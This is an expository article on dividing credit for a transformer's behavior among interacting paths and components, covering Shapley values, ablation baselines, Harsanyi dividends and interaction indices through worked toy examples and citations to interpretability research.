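# Dividing credit for a model's behavior among interacting paths with cooperative game theory

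## Paths through a model and the problem of dividing credit

Attribution, in the study of neural networks, means giving each part of a network a share of the responsibility for something the network computed. The parts can be words in the input, components inside the network, or the routes along which information travels between components. An obvious way to find a part's share is to switch it off and measure how much the output changes. This works when the parts contribute separately, but often they don't. Switching off two parts together may change the output by more or less than the sum of the separate changes, and someone then has to decide how to assign the difference. Cooperative game theory studies how a group of people might divide something they earned jointly. Mathematicians and economists have had answers since the 1950s, and neural network researchers have borrowed them.

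### The residual stream

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which bring in information from earlier positions in the text, and one multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately.

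No component overwrites what it receives. It computes an output and adds that output to the vector, so the vector at any depth is a running total of everything added so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. A recent survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Understanding AI from the Inside*, writes the stream after layer $\ell$ as

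$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\Big(\mathrm{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_k(h'_k)\Big)$$

Here $h_0$ is the vector for the token itself, $h_{k-1}$ is the stream as it enters layer $k$, and $h'_k$ is the stream after that layer adds its attention output. The heads of a layer run in parallel, and $\mathrm{Attn}_k$ is the sum of their outputs. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score for every possible next token.

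(The formula omits layer normalization, a step that rescales the stream before each component. For any one input, Barez and colleagues explain, the step is close to a linear map with a single scaling number, and researchers usually fold it into the neighboring weights. But that number depends on the whole stream, so removing one component rescales what the others contribute.)

This adding produces paths. At every component, information can go through the component or straight past it, and a series of these choices from input to output makes one path. The idea is older than its use on transformers. *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (2016) "unraveled" networks of the same additive kind and counted $2^n$ paths through $n$ layers; deleting a layer removes half of them. Later theory, including *On residual network depth* (2025), also expands networks into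 paths.

For a sense of the numbers, take GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that has become a standard test subject since Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced one of its behaviors to a circuit, meaning a subset of components and connections that together produce the behavior. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads and one MLP each. Stay at a single text position and treat every head and every MLP as one node. Within a layer, a path either skips attention or goes through one of the 12 heads, which makes 13 options, and then it either skips the MLP or goes through it, which makes 2. That is 26 choices per layer and

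$$26^{12} \approx 9.5 \times 10^{16}$$

paths in all. Deleting one MLP closes half of these, and deleting one head closes one in thirteen. The count is on the low side, too. A head takes in three things: a query and a key, which together determine where it looks, and a value, which determines what it copies. Treating these as separate entrances gives 74 choices per layer and about $2.7 \times 10^{22}$ paths, before any movement between positions.

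Most of these paths probably do very little. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) note in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* that a small set of fairly shallow paths often accounts for most of the effect in residual networks. In a two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues examined, the paths that copy information through one head and then another had only a small marginal effect, though they suspected that larger models use such paths more.

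Dividing credit among paths would be simple if each path made its own separate contribution to the output. This is nearly the case in a one-layer transformer without MLPs. Elhage and colleagues wrote such a model as a product of matrices and multiplied it out into a sum with one term per path. One of these paths, the "direct path", runs from the token to the output without entering any layer, and can only supply statistics about which token tends to follow which ("Obama" after "Barack"). Every other term belongs to one attention head. This method works because the model is linear once the attention patterns are fixed. An MLP is not linear, so its output for the sum of two signals is generally not the sum of its outputs for each. When two paths enter the same MLP, its output therefore depends on the combination of the two and is generally not a sum of separate contributions.

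### Four paths, worked by hand

Two components are enough to produce the trouble. Let the output be

$$y = x + A(x) + B\big(x + A(x)\big)$$

which is also the running example of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. Let $A$ double its input and $B$ square its input, and set $x = 1$. Then $A$ returns 2, $B$ receives $1 + 2 = 3$ and returns 9, and the output is $1 + 2 + 9 = 12$.

Four paths lead from input to output: the direct one, one through $A$, one through $B$, and one through $A$ and then $B$. To switch them on and off independently, give each path its own copy of the input:

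$$y = x_0 + A(x_1) + B\big(x_2 + A(x_3)\big)$$

(Path patching uses the same technique in real models.) Setting a copy to 1 leaves its path on, and setting it to 0 turns the path off. With all four paths off, the output is 0, so there are 12 units to account for.

| Path | Effect when added alone | Effect when removed from the full model | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Through A | 2 | 2 | 2 |
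| Through B | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Through A, then B | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Sum | 8 | 16 | 12 |

On its own, the path through $B$ gives $B$ an input of 1, which $B$ squares to 1, while the path through $A$ and then $B$ gives it an input of 2, which becomes 4. Removing the path through $B$ from the full model, however, lowers $B$'s input from 3 to 2 and its output from 9 to 4, a loss of 5. Removing the path through $A$ and then $B$ lowers the input from 3 to 1 and the output from 9 to 1, a loss of 8.

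The mismatch comes from one line of school algebra:

$$(1 + 2)^2 = 1^2 + 2^2 + 2 \cdot 1 \cdot 2$$

The last term, 4, is present only when both paths into $B$ are on. Adding each path alone to an empty model never produces this term, so the sum of those effects falls 4 short of 12. Removing either path eliminates the term, so the removal effects count it twice and their sum exceeds 12 by 4. It is sensible to measure what a path does by itself or what the model would lose without it (the path's *leave-one-out effect*), but neither measurement divides the total of 12 among the paths.

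### The Shapley value

The last column of the table does divide 12, and explaining where it comes from requires a few terms. A *player* is any unit that can receive credit. Here the players are the four paths, but they could also be words, heads or single connections. A *coalition* is a set of players left active while the others are off; four players form 16 coalitions, counting the empty one. The *value function* $v(S)$ gives the measured behavior when only coalition $S$ is active, which in the example is the output $y$. Switching a player off is *ablation*, and the *baseline* is whatever replaces it, so far always 0. The players and the value function together make up the *game*.

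Lloyd Shapley's proposal of 1953 goes like this. Line the players up in a random order, switch them on one after another, credit each with the change in value at the moment it comes on, and average over all possible orders. For a set $N$ of $n$ players, player $i$ receives

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The bracket is what $i$ adds to coalition $S$, and the fraction in front is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. In the example, the path through $B$ adds 1 if it is turned on before the path through $A$ then $B$, and 5 if it is turned on after. Each case occurs in half of the 24 orders, so its Shapley value is 3. The path through $A$ then $B$ adds 4 if it is turned on before the path through $B$ and 8 if after, so its Shapley value is 6.

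Four axioms support this particular average:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to the difference between the value with everyone active and the value with no one active.
- Symmetry: two players that add the same amount to every coalition get the same score.
- Dummy: a player that adds one fixed amount whatever the company gets exactly that amount, which is zero if it never changes anything.
- Linearity: if a value function is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs.

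The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all four axioms. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) proves this in a few steps. The proof starts with simple games, whose value is 1 if all members of some fixed group are active and 0 otherwise. The dummy axiom gives non-members zero, symmetry gives members equal shares, and efficiency makes the shares add up to 1, so the axioms determine every share. Every other value function is a weighted sum of these simple games, so linearity determines its shares too. In the four-path example, the weights, called Harsanyi dividends, are 1, 2, 1 and 4 for the single paths and 4 for the pair that meets in $B$. The Shapley value splits the pair's 4 equally, which raises the credit of its two paths from 1 and 4 to 3 and 6.

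One could argue that the path through $A$ and then $B$ should take two thirds of the joint term instead of half, because it delivers twice as much to $B$ as its partner does. The symmetry axiom rules this out, but nothing in the network itself settles the matter. *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) calls the relevance of such axioms to attribution debatable and points to two wider families of rules that keep efficiency but give up some of the other axioms. The Weber set contains every averaging over orders, including those that weight some orders more than others. The Harsanyi set contains every way of sharing each joint term among the players involved. In the example, both families allow the path through $B$ any score from 1 to 5, with its partner taking the rest of the total of 9, which is a wide range for a number that people tend to read as a measurement.

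The exact calculation takes little compute when there are only a few players. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) applies it inside a single attention head, with the query, key and value channels as three players. An active channel takes its activations from the original prompt, and an inactive one takes them from an altered prompt. The three channels form eight possible coalitions, and their scores add up to the head's total effect. But each additional player doubles the number of coalitions, so the calculation is infeasible for all the paths of GPT-2 small.

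### What goes in place of a missing part

A component that is "off" still has to output some value to the rest of the network. The common choices, which Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) set out in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, are zeros (zero ablation), the component's average output over a dataset (mean ablation), and its output on some other input (resample ablation). These choices define different games, so they don't measure the same quantity.

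Suppose the toy network's dataset contains $x = 1$ and $x = -1$ equally often, and take component $B$ as a single player. $B$ returns 9 on both inputs, since both 3 and −3 square to 9. Zero ablation of $B$ therefore lowers the output from 12 to 3. Mean ablation replaces $B$'s output with its average, and resampling replaces it with $B$'s output on the other input. Both replacements are 9, so neither changes the network's output. $B$ therefore accounts for three quarters of the output under zero ablation and none of it under the other two methods. Zero ablation credits $B$ with its whole output, while the other two credit it only with what varies over the data.

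Resample ablation finds only what differs between the two inputs, which is often why researchers choose it. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, replacing a prompt about Angela Merkel with one about Joe Biden reveals the components that deal with which leader it is. It doesn't reveal the components that deal with the answer being a country, because the answer is a country for both prompts.

None of these choices is neutral. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zero ablation for its main experiments but notes that zero is an arbitrary value to the model, so it repeats them with mean ablation. The same problem arises in games whose players are input features. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes a linear model with height, weight and gender as inputs. The credit for gender depends on which gender is coded as 0 if the baseline is all zeros,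 but not if the baseline is an average. Many researchers average over a distribution of baselines instead of using just one.

The uniqueness theorem picks out one rule for dividing credit once the game is fixed, but it doesn't determine which game to use. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) compared the ways people had turned a model into a game and found that they give very different results, with some crediting features the model never uses. The choice of game can change the scores more than the choice of rule.

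Ablation methods can also appear to disagree when they do not. In tests on subject-verb agreement, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports a result that was significant under resample ablation but not under the alternatives. A direct comparison of the ablations found no difference that remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Zero ablation had reduced the circuits' accuracy to between 0.33 and 0.51, which left little signal to measure.

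If we instead use −1 as the baseline for every copy of the input in the four-path example, the output with all paths off is $-1 - 2 + 9 = 6$. That leaves only 6 units to divide, and the Shapley values change from 1, 2, 3 and 6 to 2, 4, 0 and 0. The two paths into $B$ now get no credit, although both affect the output. Whichever is turned on first lowers the output by 8, and the other then raises it by 8, so each path's Shapley value is the average of −8 and +8.

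### One number per player

Giving each player a single number always loses some information, and a score of zero that hides two large effects is an extreme case. Consider two players and three games. In the AND game, the pair earns 1 only if both players are active. In the OR game, the pair earns 1 if at least one player is active. In the additive game, each player contributes one half, whether or not the other is active.

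| Game | Each player added alone | Each player removed singly | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| OR | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Additive | ½ | ½ | ½ |

Players in the AND game are *synergistic*, meaning they achieve more together than apart. In the OR game they are *redundant*, and either can replace the other. The Shapley value is the same in all three games. This is a serious omission for anyone planning to disable a behavior, because disabling one player is enough in the AND game but accomplishes nothing in the OR game.

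Cruder measurements have the opposite weakness. Heimersheim and Nanda use the same two gates to warn that restoring components one at a time in a corrupted run misses both inputs of an AND gate, while corrupting them one at a time in a clean run misses both inputs of an OR gate. They point out that both gates can occur in real transformers. A later head that depends on an earlier one acts like an AND gate, and a backup head, which takes over when another head fails, acts like an OR gate. Using both procedures would distinguish the gates, but it would produce two lists of scores that don't add up to the total.

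One response is to report more than one number for each player. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) records a player's smallest contribution to any coalition, its contribution alone and its largest contribution. The drop from "alone" to "smallest" measures redundancy, and the rise from "alone" to "largest" measures synergy. Each player in the AND game then has a synergy of 1 and no redundancy, and each player in the OR game has a redundancy of 1 and no synergy. But the two synergies in the AND game add up to 2, while the pair's payoff is only 1, so these numbers describe the players without dividing the credit. The method also has the baseline problem, and Aghilar and colleagues stress that the values put in place of missing parts define what is being measured.

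In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) list efficient and accurate attribution among the things the field still lacks, and object that many gradient-based methods reach only a first-order approximation of the ideal. These methods save time by using the slope of the output instead of removing anything. In the four-path example, with the baseline back at 0, the slope of $B$ at its actual input is 6, so the method predicts a loss of 6 from removing the path through $B$ and 12 from removing the path through $A$ and then $B$. The true losses are 5 and 8. Better approximations would correct these errors, but both numbers would still include the joint term. The paper lists backup behavior separately, because algorithms that search for circuits struggle with components whose importance shows only after something else has been removed.

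## Harsanyi dividends: the exact breakdown into joint effects

In the four-path example, the Shapley value split the 4 units of joint effect equally between the two paths into $B$. Harsanyi dividends keep such joint effects separate. Each coalition's dividend is the part of its value that its smaller subsets do not account for.

Suppose for now that the empty coalition has value 0. A single player's dividend is then its value alone, and a pair's dividend is the pair's value minus the values of its two members. For three players, subtracting the dividends of all the smaller groups leaves

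$$m(ijk) = v(ijk) - v(ij) - v(ik) - v(jk) + v(i) + v(j) + v(k)$$

where $ij$ is short for the coalition $\{i,j\}$. The single players come back with a plus sign because each of them belongs to two of the three pairs. Subtracting the pairs takes each player's value away twice, and once was enough. The same pattern continues for larger coalitions:

$$m(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(T)$$

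The formula adds the value of a subset $T$ if $T$ leaves out an even number of $S$'s members and subtracts it if $T$ leaves out an odd number. If the empty model has a nonzero value, that value is the dividend of the empty coalition, and the formula doesn't change.

Adding up all the dividends inside a coalition gives back its value:

$$v(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} m(T)$$

*Coalition Free Energy and Adaptive Precision in Multi-Agent Cooperation* (2026) contains a short proof. Insert the first formula into the second and count how often some particular $v(A)$ turns up. It turns up once for every coalition between $A$ and $S$. If $S$ has $k$ more players than $A$, then $\binom{k}{j}$ of these coalitions have $j$ more players than $A$, and each of them contributes $v(A)$ with the sign $(-1)^j$. The total is

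$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{k}{j}(-1)^j = (1-1)^k$$

which is 0 unless $k = 0$. (For $k = 2$ it is $1 - 2 + 1$.) Everything cancels except $v(S)$ itself.

Mathematicians also call the dividends the Möbius transform of $v$. *Polyhedral Methods for Cooperative Games* (2026) explains that they are the weights on the simple games from the uniqueness proof, which game theorists call unanimity games. A game with 20 players has $2^{20}$ dividends, or about a million. If the dividends were zero for every group larger than a pair, the remaining 210 would be enough to describe the game.

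### Harsanyi's syndicates

Shapley already had these weights in 1953. Dehez (2015), in *On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values*, credits the economist John Harsanyi with interpreting them as dividends in 1959. Harsanyi wanted to know what payoffs people would agree on if every group could bargain, and he returned to the problem in *A simplified bargaining model for the n-person cooperative game* (1963). Hart points out in *Nontransferable Utility Games and Markets* that Harsanyi's solution also covers games in which players cannot transfer their gains to each other like money, as they can in the games here.

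*The grand dividends value* (Besner, 2022) describes a model in which each player belongs at the same time to every coalition that contains him. Harsanyi called these coalitions syndicates. Each syndicate guarantees its members a payment, called the dividend, on top of whatever they receive from their other syndicates. The members share the dividend equally.

Besner gives an example of three companies that hold patents. Alone they can earn 0, 1 and 4. Companies 1 and 2 together earn 2, companies 1 and 3 earn 6, companies 2 and 3 earn 9, and all three earn 18. The dividends are therefore 0, 1 and 4 for the single companies, 1, 2 and 4 for the pairs, and 6 for the trio. Company 3 receives its own 4, half of 2, half of 4 and a third of 6, for a total of 9.

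Besner thinks company 3 should refuse. Patents can serve in several ventures at once, so company 3 could make separate deals with the other two and collect 5 from one and 6 from the other. Harsanyi's model rules this out by assuming that a new syndicate pays only what its smaller syndicates have not already paid. Nothing in a neural network can refuse a deal, so the arithmetic carries over to networks, but this objection and Harsanyi's justification for equal shares do not.

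### The Shapley value as an equal split

Harsanyi showed that a player's share of all these payments is exactly its Shapley value:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{m(S)}{|S|}$$

The reason is that when the players arrive in a random order, as before, a group's dividend enters the total only when its last member arrives, so that member gets all of it. Each member is equally likely to be last, so averaging over orders gives everyone in the group the same share.

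Dividends can reveal effects that cancel in the Shapley value's averaging. In the four-path example with a baseline of −1, both paths into $B$ had a Shapley value of 0. The dividend is −8 for each path alone and +16 for the pair, and each path's half of the 16 cancels its −8. If a player's dividends are all zero, alone and in every group, that player has no effect in the game.

### The backup game

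Let $a$ and $b$ be two paths that can replace each other, and let $c$ be a path that the behavior always needs. The value is 1 for $\{a,c\}$, $\{b,c\}$ and $\{a,b,c\}$, and 0 for every other coalition. A transformer could produce this pattern if either of two heads could supply the same information and a later component had to read it.

No player achieves anything alone, so the single dividends are 0. The pair $ab$ also has dividend 0, while $ac$ and $bc$ have dividend 1 each. For the trio,

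$$m(abc) = 1 - 0 - 1 - 1 + 0 + 0 + 0 = -1$$

Removing $a$ from the full model changes nothing, and neither does removing $b$, but removing $c$ destroys the behavior. The leave-one-out effects are therefore 0, 0 and 1. The Shapley values are

$$\phi_a = \phi_b = \tfrac12 - \tfrac13 = \tfrac16, \qquad \phi_c = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 - \tfrac13 = \tfrac23$$

The −1 corrects for double counting. $ac$ and $bc$ each account for one unit, but only one unit exists when all three paths are on. To count the members of two overlapping clubs, we likewise add the two membership lists and subtract the people who are on both. The −1 does not indicate a conflict among the three paths, since adding a path never lowers the value of any coalition.

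If $a$ and $b$ interfered with each other, so that the behavior failed with all three paths on, the trio's dividend would be −2. If their contributions added up to 2, it would be 0. A negative dividend can thus come from redundancy, interference or both. We can find interference by checking whether adding a player ever lowers a group's value. *A Tractable Class of Cooperative Games Defined by Directed Networks* (Ryzák and Kroupa, 2026) studies a class of games in which separate groups never lose by joining, and these games can have negative dividends too.

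Negative dividends also cause trouble for anyone who would rather not split equally. Suppose each player has a weight, and groups divide their dividends in proportion to the weights. Give $b$ and $c$ weight 1 and $a$ weight $w$. Then $a$ receives

$$\frac{w}{w+1} - \frac{w}{w+2}$$

which is 1/6 at $w = 2$ but only 2/15 at $w = 4$. The higher weight gives $a$ more of the positive dividend and also more of the negative one. Guillermo Owen noticed in 1968 that a larger weight can mean a smaller payoff, and Dehez, who interprets the weights as the players' relative importance, calls this an embarrassing fact.

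### Counting from the full model

All of this started from an empty model and added paths. Most ablation experiments go the other way, starting from the full model and removing things. So define the loss from removing a group $R$ as

$$w(R) = v(N) - v(N \setminus R)$$

and calculate dividends from the losses by the same formula. (This $w$ has nothing to do with the weight above.)

| Players | Value when only these are on | Dividend by adding | Loss when these are removed | Dividend by removing |
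|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| a, b | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| a, c | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| b, c | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| a, b, c | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

The behavior works if $c$ is on and at least one of $a$ and $b$ is on. It breaks if $c$ is off or if both $a$ and $b$ are off. These two sentences describe the same game, but the first gives joint effects for $ac$ and $bc$, while the second gives a single-player effect for $c$ and a joint effect for $ab$. Whether $c$ has an effect alone or only jointly with other players therefore depends on whether we start with every player off or every player on.

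The Shapley values do not change, because removing players in some order retraces the steps of adding them in the reverse order, and the Shapley value averages over all orders. From the last column, $c$ receives $1 - \tfrac13 = \tfrac23$, and $a$ and $b$ each receive $\tfrac12 - \tfrac13 = \tfrac16$.

Language model researchers often call the two versions AND interactions and OR interactions. *Quantifying In-Context Reasoning Effects and Memorization Effects in LLMs* (2024) gives the formula for the OR version and shows that, up to a sign, it is the AND formula with the present and masked states swapped. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) uses the same swap.

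The sign convention still matters after choosing the full model as the starting point. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik et al., 2024) defines a "co-Möbius transform", which measures how the members of a group interact when all other players are present. It uses values instead of losses, which reverses the sign for every group with an even number of members. The pair $ab$ then scores −1 instead of +1, but both numbers mean that $a$ and $b$ can replace each other.

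In a post, MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris suggest a quick test for interactions that compares the effect of removing several heads together with the sum of their separate effects. If the two differ, some of the heads interact. If they match, they warn that the interactions may have canceled out, which happens even in the three-path backup game. Removing $a$ and $b$ together causes a loss of 1, while their separate losses are 0, so the test detects their interaction. Removing all three paths also causes a loss of 1, but the separate losses are 0, 0 and 1, which sum to 1, so the test misses the interaction.

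Changing the baseline can rearrange the dividends more thoroughly than changing the direction. In *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021) consider the function $k(x_p - 2)(x_q - 3)$, which equals $k$ at the input $x_p = 3$, $x_q = 4$. With baseline values of 2 for $x_p$ and 3 for $x_q$, the only nonzero dividend is $k$ for the pair, and each input has a Shapley value of $k/2$. With a baseline of 1 for both inputs, the dividends are $2k$ for the empty coalition, $-4k$ for $x_p$ alone, $-3k$ for $x_q$ alone, and $6k$ for the pair. The Shapley values become $-k$ for $x_p$ and 0 for $x_q$.

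The paper treats the first baseline as correct and the second as a mistake that breaks one joint effect into four pieces. It proposes learning baselines that remove the existing joint effects without creating new ones, and measures success by the ratio of leftover and newly created effects. On images of handwritten digits, the ratio was 1.17 for baselines of zero, 0.30 for averages and 0.22 for learned values. The learned values had an advantage because they were optimized for much the same thing that the ratio measures. The paper also assumes that the baseline with the simplest breakdown is the right one. This seems reasonable for a function that someone wrote down as a product, but a trained network may not be simple with any baseline.

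### When the reference is a distribution

We can average the output over many values of a missing input instead of replacing it with one fixed value. Statisticians have long used such averages to break functions down, a method called functional analysis of variance, or functional ANOVA. It starts with the average output, then adds the effect of knowing each input, then whatever each pair adds beyond its individual effects, and so on. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that, for particular input values, these effects are exactly the Harsanyi dividends of the game in which $v(S)$ is the average output with the inputs in $S$ held fixed.

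Drawing missing values from a distribution, however, requires choosing which distribution to use. If $x$ is present and $y$ is missing, the values for $y$ can come from the whole dataset (the marginal version) or only from examples that match $x$ (the conditional version). The two versions agree when $x$ and $y$ are independent, but when $x$ and $y$ are correlated, even a purely additive function can have an interaction under the conditional version.

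The difference is visible in a small example where $f(x,y) = xy$, each input is 0 or 1, and the output to explain is $f(1,1) = 1$.

| Reference | Starting value | x | y | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both inputs fixed at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Independent fair coins | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ |
| Coins that always match, marginal | ½ | 0 | 0 | ½ |
| Coins that always match, conditional | ½ | ½ | ½ | −½ |
| Coins that always match, cumulant-style | ½ | ¼ | ¼ | 0 |

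If the coins always match, $x = 1$ implies $y = 1$. The conditional version therefore credits each input with the whole rise from ½ to 1, and the pair's −½ removes the overlap, as in the backup game. The marginal version avoids this overlap but has to evaluate the function at (1, 0), an input that never occurs in the data. For a real network, we don't know whether the output on such an input is meaningful.

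The last row follows MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris (2023), in *Generalized Wick Decompositions*, who generalize a classical way of splitting up products of random variables. Their term for a pair is

$$f(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_Y f(x,Y) - \mathbb{E}_X f(X,y) + 2\,\mathbb{E}_X\mathbb{E}_Y f(X,Y) - \mathbb{E}_{X,Y} f(X,Y)$$

where $\mathbb{E}_X\mathbb{E}_Y$ draws the two inputs separately and $\mathbb{E}_{X,Y}$ draws them together from the data. For independent inputs this reduces to the functional ANOVA term. For correlated inputs it also takes account of how often the two values occur together. The pair scores 0 in the table because two 1s together are nothing unusual when the coins always match. Unlike the marginal terms, each of these terms apart from the starting value averages to zero over the data.

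The same paper defines an average interaction, $\mathbb{E}_{X,Y} f - \mathbb{E}_X\mathbb{E}_Y f$, which is the covariance when $f$ is a product. For the matching coins it is ½ − ¼ = ¼. This quantity suits path patching because in an ordinary run every path's copy of the input holds the same prompt. Comparing draws of two copies together with separate draws measures how much it matters that both paths carry information about the same prompt. However, the number of terms grows quickly because the breakdown has one for every way of sorting the inputs into groups, which gives 2 terms for two inputs, 5 for three and 15 for four.

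### Exact for any table of numbers

*Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2021) proves that the dividends reproduce a network's output on all $2^n$ masked versions of an input. In one of its examples, the words "take", "it" and "easy" have a joint effect that none of them has alone, because together they mean "calm down". According to the paper, the theorem shows that a graph of such effects "faithfully encodes the inference logic" of the network.

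The theorem is correct, but this reading of it is too strong. The proof uses only the binomial cancellation given above and no facts about neural networks. If the values of $v$ for the eight coalitions of three players were set by rolling a die for each, the dividends would still reproduce every roll exactly, even though no mechanism connects the rolls. The formula turns $2^n$ numbers into $2^n$ other numbers without losing information, much like a change of coordinates.

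*Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (2024) adds that the alternating sign is the only coefficient that guarantees a match on every masked input. This is true once we choose to describe the game by groups whose members must all be present. The backup game can also be described by removals, and that description reproduces every value exactly too, so exactness is not a reason to prefer either one.

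The dividends also cannot distinguish between two networks that behave alike. One network might compute the backup game by taking the larger of $a$ and $b$ and multiplying it by $c$. Another might have three separate units that compute $ac$, $bc$ and $-abc$, and add the results. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ are inputs that are either 0 or 1, both networks have the same value table and therefore the same dividends, but only the second has a unit that computes the $-abc$ term behind the dividend of −1. If the players are heads or paths instead, the dividends summarize real interventions on the model's parts, but they still contain no information beyond the ablation results used to compute them.

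Stronger evidence would require a result that the algebra does not guarantee, such as dividends from one prompt predicting the effects of ablations on another prompt. Finding that a few dividends are enough to describe a trained network's behavior would also be informative, because describing a table of random numbers generally takes nearly all of them.

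## Interaction indices and the axioms they give up

A full list of dividends is too long to read except in very small games. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so a game with the heads as players has $2^{144}$ dividends (about $2 \times 10^{43}$), but the heads form only 10,296 pairs. An *interaction index* assigns scores only to groups of players up to a maximum size, called the order. An order-one index scores each player, as the Shapley value does, and an order-two index also scores each pair.

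Pair scores can reveal things that single scores hide. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *FAITH-SHAP*, explained the verdicts of a language model that judged whether movie reviews were positive. In a review beginning "I have Never forgot this movie", the words "Never" and "forgot" each counted against a positive verdict, but the pair scored +0.818 in favor of one. (The shorter list doesn't necessarily save work, since calculating it exactly still generally takes the value of every coalition.)

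The simplest index would keep the dividends of single players and pairs and drop the rest. In the backup game, where $a$ and $b$ can replace each other and $c$ is always needed, this leaves out the trio's dividend of −1, so the scores add up to 2 instead of 1. An index of order two has no entry for trios, so the −1 has to go into other entries, and the indices differ mainly in which entries it goes into.

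### Why the four Shapley axioms are not enough

The Shapley axioms carry over to pairs with small changes. A dummy player gets zero in every pair it belongs to, and efficiency requires the single and pair scores to add up to the total effect.

By linearity, it is enough to decide how to share one dividend at a time. Suppose three players have a joint dividend of 1 and nothing else happens in the game. Symmetry gives each of the three players the same score $q$ and each of the three pairs the same score $p$. The dummy axiom gives zero to everything that involves an outsider. Efficiency then requires

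$$3p + 3q = 1$$

If only single players receive credit, each player's share $q$ must satisfy $3q = 1$, and the only solution is the Shapley value. If pairs can also receive credit, there are infinitely many solutions. For example, giving each pair 1/3 and each player 0 satisfies all four axioms, and so does giving each pair 1/2 and each player −1/6.

*SHAP-IQ* (Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues, 2023) calls the right extension of the Shapley value to groups an open question and lists three main proposals, each with its own extra axiom. The oldest of the three gives up the efficiency axiom.

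### Averaging a pair's joint effect

Suppose a coalition $T$ is already on, and we want to know how $i$ and $j$ affect each other in that context. Their joint effect is

$$\Delta_{ij}(T) = v(T \cup ij) - v(T \cup i) - v(T \cup j) + v(T)$$

The joint effect of two players is positive if each makes the other more useful and negative if each makes the other less useful. It can depend on which other players are on. In the backup game, $a$ and $b$ have a joint effect of 0 when $c$ is off, because neither has any effect then, and −1 when $c$ is on, because only one of them is needed.

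The *Shapley interaction index* averages the joint effect over contexts. Treat the pair as one merged player, put everyone in a random order, and measure the joint effect at the moment the merged player arrives. In the backup game, $c$ comes before the merged $ab$ half the time, so $ab$ scores −1/2. The pair $ac$ has a joint effect of 1 without $b$ and 0 with $b$, so it scores 1/2, and $bc$ does too. In terms of dividends, a group $S$ receives

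$$I_{\text{Sh}}(S) = \sum_{T \supseteq S} \frac{m(T)}{|T| - |S| + 1}$$

This is the Shapley value's equal split, with $S$ counted as one player. If $S$ is a pair, the pair and the third player each get half of a trio's dividend.

*Axiomatic characterizations of probabilistic and cardinal-probabilistic interaction indices*, by Fujimoto, Kojadinovic and Marichal, traces the pair version to Owen and reports that Murofushi and Soneda rediscovered it twenty years later. Grabisch and Roubens, who believed that game theorists had never considered interaction, introduced the axioms in *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players in cooperative games* (1999). They kept linearity, symmetry and the dummy axiom, required the single scores to be the Shapley values, and added a recursive axiom. This axiom sets a pair's score equal to one player's score when the other is always on,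 minus that same player's score when the other is always off. The same rule extends to larger groups, one player at a time.

We can check the rule in the backup game. If $c$ is always on, $a$ and $b$ play the OR game, and $a$ has a Shapley value of 1/2. If $c$ is always off, $a$ gets 0. The difference, 1/2, is the pair score for $ac$. If $b$ is always on, $a$ adds nothing and gets 0. If $b$ is always off, $a$ and $c$ play the AND game, and $a$ gets 1/2. The difference, −1/2, is the pair score for $ab$.

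*Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* mentions the criticism that the recursive axiom exists only to make the index unique, and Fujimoto and colleagues call the axiom "tailor-made". They replace it with a condition on *partnerships*, groups whose members achieve nothing until all of them are present. Since a partnership behaves like a single player, its joint score should equal the score it would get as one player. This condition leads to the same Shapley interaction index without the recursive axiom.

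Efficiency is the more serious loss. The Shapley values already add up to the whole total, so the pair scores are extra. In the backup game, the single scores add up to 1 and the pair scores to 1/2, for a total of 3/2 instead of 1. The excess grows with the number of players in a joint effect. If 20 players have one joint dividend of 1 and no other effects, their 190 pairs score 1/19 each, which adds up to 10. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2020), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, object that the Shapley interaction index amplifies interactions in this way. Each score is still fine on its own, since it is an average of joint effects and such averages need not add up to any particular total.

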